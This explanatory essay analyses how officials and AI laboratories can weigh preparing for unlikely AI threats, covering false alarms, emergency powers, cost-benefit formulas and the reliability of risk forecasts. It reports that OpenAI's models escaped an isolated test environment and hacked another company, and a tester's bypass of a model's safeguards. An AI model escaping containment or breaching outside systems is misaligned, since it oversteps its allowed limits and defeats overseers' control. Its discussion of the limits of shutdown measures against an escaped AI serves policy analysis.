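# How much to prepare for unlikely AI threats without doing harm in the process

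## The decision and its two kinds of error

Some of the harms that people fear from artificial intelligence are unlikely but would be very damaging. Preparing for them takes resources and sometimes causes harm itself. AI companies and governments still have to decide how much to prepare, usually with little evidence.

Take an official in a security ministry and the head of a laboratory that trains frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. Advisers tell each that a serious AI threat has a 3% chance of occurring within the next few years. The official could ask for money, draft emergency rules or try to make a company withdraw a product. The laboratory head could test the next model for longer, release it to fewer people or stop training it. Either could also do nothing, which would turn out fine 97 times out of 100.

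Policymakers can err by preparing for a threat that never arrives or by being unprepared for one that does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may introduce measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds an argument for readers who care mostly about AI's benefits. An AI disaster could set off a public backlash and stall the technology for decades, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power. On that view, even people who dislike regulation should worry about being unprepared.

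One kind of error is a false alarm, which is a warning or an emergency response that no threat follows. The other is a miss, which is a threat that arrives with no warning or after a warning that nobody acted on.

With the evidence fixed, reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other. Suppose the laboratory tests each new model for its ability to help a novice make a pathogen. The scores of models that would help overlap with the scores of models that would not, since a model can do well on exam questions and still be useless to someone working in a lab. The laboratory has to set its threshold for safeguards somewhere in that overlap. If it lowers the threshold, more harmless models get expensive safeguards, and if it raises the threshold, more dangerous models are released without them. A better test can reduce both kinds of error.

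In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached its danger threshold for weapons. This was a precautionary activation, which means applying a safeguard before anyone knows whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Some preparations largely avoid the trade-off between the two kinds of error. A hospital that patches its software against an AI-run attack is also safer from ordinary criminals, and it loses little if the AI-run attack never comes.

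Either error is hard to identify in hindsight. If a threat has a 3% chance of occurring, sensible preparation for it will look wasted 97 times in 100, and preparation that deters an attacker will look like a false alarm. People still learn from these outcomes. If officials issued a warning for every such threat, the false alarm ratio (the share of warnings that the event does not follow) would be 97%. Many false or trivial warnings can reduce compliance, which is the share of people or units that act on a warning. This decline is called alert fatigue, and it means a false alarm today can contribute to a miss later.

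### Three threats

Help with biological or chemical weapons means that a model gives someone enough guidance to make a weapon they could not otherwise make. Bengio and colleagues note that models can already supply details about pathogens and laboratory instructions at an expert's level. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. It is much less clear how much the difficulty of getting and handling the materials still stops people who have the instructions. There could be very little warning, and the first public sign of an attack might be people arriving for medical treatment.

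Small cyberattacks are routine, but an attack large enough to stop power, payments or hospital care across a region has a few percent chance. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations, and AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. In an earlier competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders need the same skill to find and patch vulnerabilities, so it is difficult to keep a model from attackers without also keeping it from defenders.

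Loss of control means that an AI system is acting and no one can direct or stop it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, attributes it to human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from misuse and ordinary breakdowns, because in those cases the authorities can order an owner to act. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities for it. That judgement soon looked outdated, as OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into another company.

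### From plans to emergency powers

Preparation is everything people do to reduce a threat's harm before the threat appears, from writing a plan to halting a training run. Standing readiness is the level of preparation they maintain all the time. Mobilization is a costly, temporary increase above that level in response to a warning. How much standing readiness they need depends on lead time, the time between a usable warning and the harm. If a response takes three weeks to organise and the warning comes three days before the harm, only what is already in place will help.

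Plans and exercises are the cheapest preparations, and the head of an agency or laboratory can order them without asking anyone. CNAS wants US agencies to write contingency plans for AI scenarios, so that policymakers can act faster in a crisis, and to hold regular tabletop exercises, in which officials and company staff talk through an imagined incident. Such plans could fill an obvious gap, since Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Agreeing on thresholds would take a few meetings, though they might be difficult.

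Monitoring costs more, and private companies do most of it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and watch user queries for signs of misuse, and how companies that rent out computing power can look for AI systems copying themselves. Governments get much of their information from reports that companies are required to file. In California, a large developer has 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours for safety incidents when its law takes effect in January 2027. China goes further before release, requiring many public-facing models to pass a security assessment.

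Many developers set out their tests and planned responses in a safety framework, a company's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Its core is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a specified precaution if a specified sign of danger appears. The argument for these commitments, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, is that people can agree to them even if they disagree about whether the danger is close.

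Hardening systems and building stockpiles take money and months or years. A president can order the hardening of the government's own computers, and Donald Trump did so on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 30 days to start prioritising cyber defence. For rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which the president does not run, the order provides only for easier access to tools and services. Even that needs funding, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear who pays. Similarly, a health ministry can plan a stockpile of vaccines or protective masks, but a legislature has to pay for it. For the laboratory head, hardening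 means tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy.

Restricted release means letting only some people use a model, or nobody for a while. A company can restrict its own model whenever it likes. In the United States, at least, it is less clear whether the government can do so. The June executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this scheme authorises mandatory licensing.

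Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the department was most likely relying on export-control rules that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, immediately and without public consultation. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), no government had used export controls this way on frontier models before. Anthropic cooperated rather than sue, which left the legal basis untested.

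Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reported. In August the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework, but it had still not published the text when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. By December Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, had described a bill that requires approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration was already doing. The executive branch can therefore restrict a release in practice, under rules the public has not seen.

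The laboratory head has the authority to order a pause in training, as OpenAI's leaders did in August and September 2026. A pause is expensive because costly hardware and staff lose time while rivals continue. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of them have not published the safety frameworks they also promised there, so the pledge to stop deserves some doubt. A government official would probably need a new law to impose a pause.

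Emergency powers are the far end of the range, and they are weaker than people tend to assume. Colgan and colleagues set out six responses to an AI system that has escaped its operator, running from the most precise to the bluntest:

| Response | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the firm deploying it |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider |
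| Shut down the model | Developer |
| Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, the operator of a shared data centre |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government |

Government appears only in the last row. In the other rows, it has to persuade or compel private firms, and compelling them through the courts takes time. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a data centre's power quickly. Cutting it might not work anyway, because on-site backup supplies kept data centres running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. Their analysis covers systems on hardware that someone can locate. These measures would not stop an agent that can copy itself elsewhere faster than officials can issue an order.

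To fill the gap, members of Congress have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm and would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). China already has a general emergency law that divides emergency management into four phases, from prevention to reconstruction. Its regulators also moved quickly in early 2026 to restrict an AI agent called OpenClaw in state-owned firms and government offices, though the concern was data security rather than catastrophic harm.

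### What preparing costs

Direct spending on things like salaries, equipment and stockpiled vaccines is the easiest cost to see. Benefits forgone are what people would have gained without the preparation, such as the work customers would have done with a model during a delay. Self-inflicted damage is harm that the preparation causes beyond the direct spending, leaving someone worse off or less safe than before. Budgets rarely include it.

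The order against Anthropic imposed all of these in the eighteen days before the Commerce Department lifted it. Officials and engineers spent the time negotiating and working on the government's concerns. Customers around the world, nearly all of them harmless, lost access to the models. As for self-inflicted damage, analysts at the think tank CEPA concluded that an order meant to stop cyberattacks ended up hurting cyber defenders, though how badly is hard to say. Rozenshtein thought controls on the models could also do this kind of harm by locking out some of the Anthropic researchers needed to fix the problem, because they were foreigners.

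The two sides dispute the facts that determine whether the order was a false alarm. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown a way around Fable's safeguards serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that a tester had found a narrow trick exposing a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, the order added very little safety, since an attacker could have used another company's model. But eighteen days without a product may have been a small loss if Sacks was right.

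The end of the episode was as loosely defined as its beginning. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Nobody outside the talks could have checked that condition beforehand. The alternative is a stand-down rule, which sets in advance the condition for easing or ending a precaution. Without one, the lost benefits and self-inflicted damage keep growing until somebody feels safe enough to end the precaution.

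Two more terms connect these costs with the 3%. The cost-loss ratio is the cost of protecting divided by the loss that protection would avert. If a stockpile would halve the deaths in an epidemic, only that half counts as averted loss. The break-even probability is the probability of the threat at which preparing and not preparing have the same expected cost, meaning the average cost over many such cases. An official who counts only direct spending will set that probability too low and prepare for threats that don't justify the full cost.

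## How far estimates of a few percent can be trusted

Insurers estimate the chance of a car crash by counting earlier crashes. Nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe, because there hasn't been one. An adviser who puts such a threat at 3% has to rely on people's judgement, a model of how the disaster might unfold, or both.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figure, 5%, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Each researcher received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The 5% is the median answer from the 1,321 who were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

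The mean answer to the same question was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these results with those from an audience at Harvard, whose median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%. The audience chose to attend, so its median probably reflects who goes to such events more than it reflects the risk from AI.

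Another version of the researchers' question asked about the same outcome, but only if it resulted from people's inability to control advanced AI. That is one of several ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the first version. The two groups answered almost alike, with 47% of the first and 51% of the second giving a probability of at least 10%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, that small shift was enough to double the median, so differences of that size between surveys mean very little.

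About 15% of the invited researchers took part, and critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, answers in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is good evidence against the critics' suspicion, but it is less reassuring about the estimate itself, because people who had barely considered the question gave the same median answer as everyone else.

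### Forecasters and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute puts similar questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars. In its 2022 tournament, the participants spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

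In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert gave a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. The superforecasters had been much less worried than the experts about extinction, but they were slightly more worried about this smaller disaster.

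The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 0.08% by 2030 if AI improves slowly and at 1% if it improves rapidly.

To combine those two figures, an official would need the probability of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) originally gave this as 23% by 2030, but the institute corrected the report after readers objected. The question had asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events. A respondent could answer 23% while thinking rapid progress almost certainly wouldn't happen.

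*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy.

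Assuming companies and governments add no new AI safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. They gave weapons and cyberattacks, which the study treats as a single risk, a 21% chance. Assuming practical and cost-effective safeguards, they lowered that estimate to 12% but still gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

There are reasons to discount these numbers. Putting a million deaths on the same level as $100 billion implies that a life is worth $100,000. An expert picturing an expensive cyberattack and one picturing a pandemic would have put their points in the same place. The 24 risks also can't be added together, because many of the catastrophes would overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that their experts had no record as forecasters, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters do.

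The institute's panel provides a rough check. Its experts thought that if the 50-death or $100 billion event happens, there is a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Applied to the 62% probability of the event, that gives about a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts considered only weapons and cyberattacks, and their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher, so their probability should have been lower, but it was higher. Some of the gap may come from the less tangible harms that the Delphi study included, and from its use of means where the institute used medians, but the two panels still seem to disagree.

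### How the definition and the date change the figure

| Event | Who estimated it | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Institute's experts, 2026 | 2050 | 62% |
| Catastrophe from AI weapons and cyberattacks, no new safeguards | Delphi experts, 2025 | 2030 | 21% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity, slow progress | Institute's experts, 2026 | 2030 | 0.08% |
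| | | 2050 | 1% |
| | | 2100 | 2% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity, rapid progress | Institute's experts, 2026 | 2030 | 1% |
| | | 2050 | 5% |
| | | 2100 | 10% |
| Human extinction from AI | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 0.38% |
| | AI experts, 2022 | 2100 | 3% |

An adviser could present almost any number from this table as "the risk from AI". For the catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the estimate for 2100 is 25 times the estimate for 2030 if progress is slow, and 10 times if it is rapid. Yearly figures look smaller still, but a constant risk of 0.3% a year comes to nearly 6% over twenty years.

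Whether a forecast comes true also depends on the exact wording of the question. The institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order against Anthropic came two days after the survey closed, but it did not count, because the models were already public.

### Modelling the steps

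An analyst can also break a catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiply those chances together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) discusses earlier work that maps the main pathways to a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

A biological attack might require that someone wants to make a weapon, gets useful help from a model, obtains the materials, produces the pathogen and manages to release it. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of all five is about 3%. At 40% per step it is 1%, and at 60% it is nearly 8%. Few people could say with confidence which of those is right. A chain of steps also covers only one route to the disaster, so an analyst who forgets the other routes will underestimate the total.

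Models of AI progress have also produced widely different results. Grace and colleagues list several whose median dates for AI reaching general human-level ability run from 2052 to beyond the year 3000. Still, writing down the steps behind an estimate shows people where they disagree.

### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of extinction from AI. Part of their argument is that when a state restricts what people may do, for instance by stopping companies from releasing their models openly, it owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. They want people to ask AI forecasters for evidence, as everyone would if somebody announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years.

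A forecaster might base an estimate on similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. Car insurers have a good one. For human extinction from AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't learn from any of these whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

A good theory could make up for the missing history. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed and use physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to cause one. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has equations for either.

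That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or higher, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the sort of speculation that anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good track record doesn't make a forecaster reliable on rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Telling from their scores which forecaster is better would require checking roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections could therefore overstate the probability of rare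 disasters ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing.

Estimates of a few percent may be too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also makes it safer to guess high, because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Averaging many forecasts does not remove a bias that the forecasters share.

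Narayanan and Kapoor worry about officials multiplying such a number by billions of lives, because even 1% then seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They do not object to forecasting nearer and better-defined outcomes, such as AI's effect on jobs.

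Narayanan and Kapoor's point about track records is hard to answer. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a prediction about an unprecedented event. A reader who commented on the essay made a similar point, asking whether the uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside the reasons forecasters might guess too low, because they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political position, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

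The critique also fits some threats better than others. Cyberattacks have a long record that analysts can count. Loss of control now has some small incidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026. But nobody can yet say how the frequency of small escapes relates to that of large ones, whereas astronomers can say this for small and large asteroids.

### When a rough number is enough

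AI Impacts replies that policymakers have to guess, because rushing a technology and regulating it are both bets on the future. The guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

Many decisions don't need a precise estimate. An official only has to know whether the probability of a threat is above or below the break-even probability, at which acting becomes worthwhile. If an emergency plan is worth writing when the probability is above 0.01%, it makes no difference whether the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% or the AI experts' estimate of 3% is right. But if a long pause in training is worthwhile only above 2%, the two estimates lead to opposite decisions.

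So the reply works well for measures that impose little burden, many of which Narayanan and Kapoor would accept. It works less well for the burdensome restrictions they oppose, where the threshold is more likely to fall within the range of disputed estimates. The threshold is also partly a guess, since it depends on how much harm the measure would prevent.

The probability also has to be for the event and period that the measure covers. An estimate of extinction by 2100 is little help to a health ministry deciding whether to buy masks that expire in five years.

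### Pricing imagined disasters

People can only give a probability to a disaster that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for thinking of more of them, with a method the US government already uses for terrorism insurance. In one exercise, officials asked insurers to imagine a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium on a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. They also specified the wind direction. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' injuries.

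Under the proposal, an agency (a government office, non-profit organisation or insurance firm) would write equally detailed scenarios about AI. In one example, a terrorist asks an AI system for poisons that are cheap to make, gets into a laboratory and leaves a nerve agent in twenty New York subway cars, which then carry 5,000 passengers. The agency would send the scenario to a separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers. They would estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. The agency would combine their answers with estimates based on real events, publish the results with the scenario, and start on the next one.

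A scenario's expected annual loss is λ × ξ, where λ is the expected number of such events in a year and ξ is the average loss from each. If λ is 0.005 and ξ is $200 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. An analyst who skips the exercise might still think of the scenario, with probability π, so their estimate will be too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average. If π is 30%, the shortfall is $700 million a year.

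Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and the underwriters apart so that the underwriters can read each story sceptically. Someone who has spent weeks making a disaster vivid will find it hard to judge that it will probably never happen. The separation helps only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. If they share the writers' fears, one exaggerated scenario could push the total past the point where a regulator would ban or delay a product. This is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other scenarios to set against it.

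Insurers in the terrorism exercise were asked mainly about losses. Carpenter and colleagues also want probabilities, which are harder to estimate, and the underwriters would have no past claims to check them against. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore still applies to the numbers. The scenarios may be more useful than the prices, because they show where somebody could step in. In the subway case, a suspicious request to the AI system could prompt security agencies to check laboratories that stock the ingredients. So far the case for the method is mathematical, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the best test would be to try it.

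### Deciding with a range

An official with a range of estimates can work out what to do at the lowest estimate and again at the highest. A Forecasting Research Institute memo on AI and biological risk gives a usable range. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models achieved certain test results.

Suppose that better disease surveillance is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1% a year. The official should pay for it, because both estimates are higher than that. A ban on every model that has any knowledge of biology might be justified only above 10%, which neither estimate reaches. Restricting the release of one model might be worthwhile above 1%, which lies between the two estimates. That decision depends on whether models have achieved the test results, so the official should find out before arguing more about probabilities.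 The institute also found that the experts were underestimating what models could already do, so the higher estimate may have been closer to the truth even then.

Choosing the ends of the range takes judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of superforecasters' estimates and the middle half of AI experts' estimates together ranged from almost zero to 12%, and many expensive measures would be justified at the top of that range but not at the bottom. Ranges also go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported in the spring of 2026 that its panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

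When the low and high ends of a range of estimates lead to different answers, an observation that could settle the matter is the most useful thing to look for. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 22 people searched together for such observations. Some of them put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and others at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would, on average, change their estimates the most.

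"On average" matters because a dramatic finding is of little use if it is extremely unlikely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a result that would raise an estimate from 1% to 30% moves it by an average of about 0.03 percentage points, while an even chance of a result that would raise it from 1% to 3% moves it by a full point. For biological weapons, a good candidate is a laboratory trial of whether novices do better with a model's help. The trial would be worth paying for if its result could move the estimate across the break-even probability and would arrive before the official has to decide.

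## When a small probability justifies acting, and how much to spend

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for how likely a storm must be to justify preparing for it. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a regional governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. An evacuation costs C. If the governor does nothing and the hurricane hits, the loss is L, which includes human suffering as well as money. The rule assumes that an evacuation would prevent the whole loss.

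If the hurricane has probability p of hitting the city, the average loss from doing nothing is p × L. Evacuating costs C whether or not the hurricane hits. The governor should evacuate when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. If an evacuation costs a tenth of the loss, the governor should order one whenever the probability is above 10%, even though a hurricane with a 15% chance of hitting the city will probably miss it.

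A forecast that gives a probability is more useful than one that says only yes or no, because people with different costs should act at different probabilities. Palmer and Richardson compared the two for summer rain in Europe in 2014. The yes-or-no forecast was worthless to anyone whose protection was very cheap or very expensive compared with the loss. Those people would have done better to look up how often it usually rains and then protect themselves always or never. A laboratory is similarly unhelpful if it announces only whether a new model is dangerous. A hospital that can patch its software cheaply might act on a 2% chance of an attack, while a regulator thinking of withdrawing the model might wait for 30%.

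### When protection is partial and does damage

Few precautions against AI threats would prevent the whole loss, and some do damage of their own. Let e be the share of the loss that a precaution averts, and let D be its self-inflicted damage. An official who acts pays C + D and still faces the rest of the loss, which costs p × (1 − e) × L on average. An official who does nothing faces p × L. The two are equal when

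p = (C + D) / (e × L)

and this is the break-even probability.

Suppose that an AI-run cyberattack would cost $1,000bn and that an emergency programme would avert 40% of that, or $400bn. The programme costs $5bn and does $4bn of damage, perhaps by keeping useful tools from the people who defend networks. It breaks even if the probability of the attack is 9/400, or 2.25%. At a 3% probability, the programme is justified, because it averts $12bn of losses on average and costs $9bn in total. But if the programme does $10bn of damage instead, the break-even probability rises to 3.75%, and at a 3% probability it costs $3bn more than it saves on average.

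An official who forgot about D would have put the break-even probability at 1.25% in both cases and gone ahead both times. Possible damage counts towards D in proportion to its probability, so a one-in-five chance of $20bn of damage adds $4bn. Alert fatigue also adds to D.

The formula can also be used to find break-even values. If everyone accepts the 3%, the programme is worthwhile as long as its damage stays below $7bn. It has to avert at least 30% of the loss if everyone accepts the $4bn of damage. Officials who will never agree on the probability of an attack may still be able to agree on whether the programme meets one of these thresholds.

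People dislike large losses more than in proportion to their size, which is why they buy insurance, but the formula leaves this out. A government might reasonably pay more than $12bn to avoid a 3% chance of losing $400bn. Accounting for this aversion lowers the break-even probability, though a precaution with a small chance of doing enormous damage deserves the same extra caution.

### How many attacks would justify the spending?

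Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied this calculation to the increase in US domestic security spending since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nobody knew how many attacks there would have been without the extra spending, so they worked out how many there would have to have been for it to break even.

By 2009, federal, state and local governments were spending about $75bn a year more on security than in 2001. Mueller and Stewart assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public had already halved the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45% of the original risk, a figure they considered generous. They put the loss from a small successful attack, such as the car bomb that failed to go off in Times Square in 2010, at $100m, also a high estimate. To break even, the new spending had to stop $75bn / ($100m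 × 0.45) = 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day.

| Loss from each attack | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $100m | 1,667 a year |
| $1bn | 167 a year |
| $5bn (more than the 2005 London bombings) | 33 a year |
| $200bn (11 September 2001) | About 1 a year |
| $5,000bn (nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal) | 1 in 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart concluded that the spending was excessive, and for ordinary attacks it is hard to disagree. The last row fits their conclusion less well. One attack in thirty years is a chance of about 3% a year, and *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) cites an estimate that put the chance of nuclear terrorism at about 7% a year. Mueller and Stewart answer that anyone who believes such a figure should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism, not on general protection. That is a good answer, and it applies to AI. A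 government that justifies a budget by the risk of an engineered pandemic should spend it on things that would help in one.

The $75bn leaves out most of the side effects. Mueller and Stewart estimate that in 2009 private firms spent another $10bn, and that insurance, passenger delays, lost output and extra road deaths cost $47bn. With those included, the country would have needed to stop about 2,900 small attacks a year to justify the total cost.

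Mueller and Stewart's test covers the whole increase in spending, so they accept that some individual measures may still have been worthwhile. They could compare their answer with decades of records on terrorism. An official using the test on an AI threat can still work out how often the threat would have to occur to justify the spending, but will have much less to compare the answer with.

### How much protection to buy

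An official has to decide how much to spend as well as whether to spend. In principle, the official should keep spending until the last dollar averts one dollar of expected loss.

In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb applied this idea to computer security. In their model, v is the probability that an attack succeeds and L is the loss, already multiplied by the chance that someone attacks at all. The expected loss is therefore v × L. Spending an amount z reduces the probability of success from v to S(z, v), and the firm chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

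(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

Gordon and Loeb tried two families of formulas for how security spending lowers the chance of a breach. In both, the best amount to spend was never more than about 37% of the expected loss.

The 37% comes from diminishing returns. Suppose each extra dollar removes the same percentage of whatever risk remains. The firm spends little if protection is very effective, because a small sum removes nearly all the risk, and nothing if protection is too ineffective to be worth buying. Spending is highest between these extremes, where the firm pays 37% of the expected loss and removes 63% of the risk.

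The University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) reports that Gordon, Loeb and their colleague Lei Zhou recommend the same ceiling for spending on defense against AI-driven cyberattacks. The ceiling is a reasonable starting point, but it does not always hold. Gordon and Loeb assumed that the risk stays the same if nothing is spent, that a system with no vulnerability stays that way, and that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the last without ever removing it completely. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found a formula that meets all these conditions and still justifies spending almost 50% of the expected loss. When Willemson relaxed a technical smoothness condition, the figure came close to 100%.

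In Willemson's examples, a firm can buy complete or nearly complete protection at a definite price. As its spending approaches that price, each additional dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk. The 37% ceiling is safe as long as that percentage doesn't grow. It might grow for a laboratory that can almost rule out remote theft of a model by keeping it on computers with no outside connection. Such a laboratory could sensibly spend more than 37%.

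The ceiling also depends on whose losses the firm counts. The University of Maryland researchers note that a breach can hurt customers, business partners and national security. A laboratory that counts only its own losses will spend too little to prevent the theft of a model that could harm strangers. At a 3% probability, society's expected loss from the $1,000bn cyberattack is $30bn, and the ceiling is 37% of that, or about $11bn. The programme that costs $9bn, including the damage it does, is under this ceiling, and the one that costs $15bn is over it.

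### Jones's model of extinction risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of its income a country should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at roughly $10m when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

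In the model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x so as to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the wellbeing the person gets from consuming c, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction at the end of a period, which Jones sets at ten years. V is the value of the life the person would have after that, and β reduces it a little because it lies in the future. Spending more on safety means consuming less now for a better chance of being alive later. The best amount to spend is reached when the last dollar does as much good spent on safety as it would spent on consumption.

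Jones assumes that the risk falls as spending rises, with diminishing returns:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × exp(−αx)

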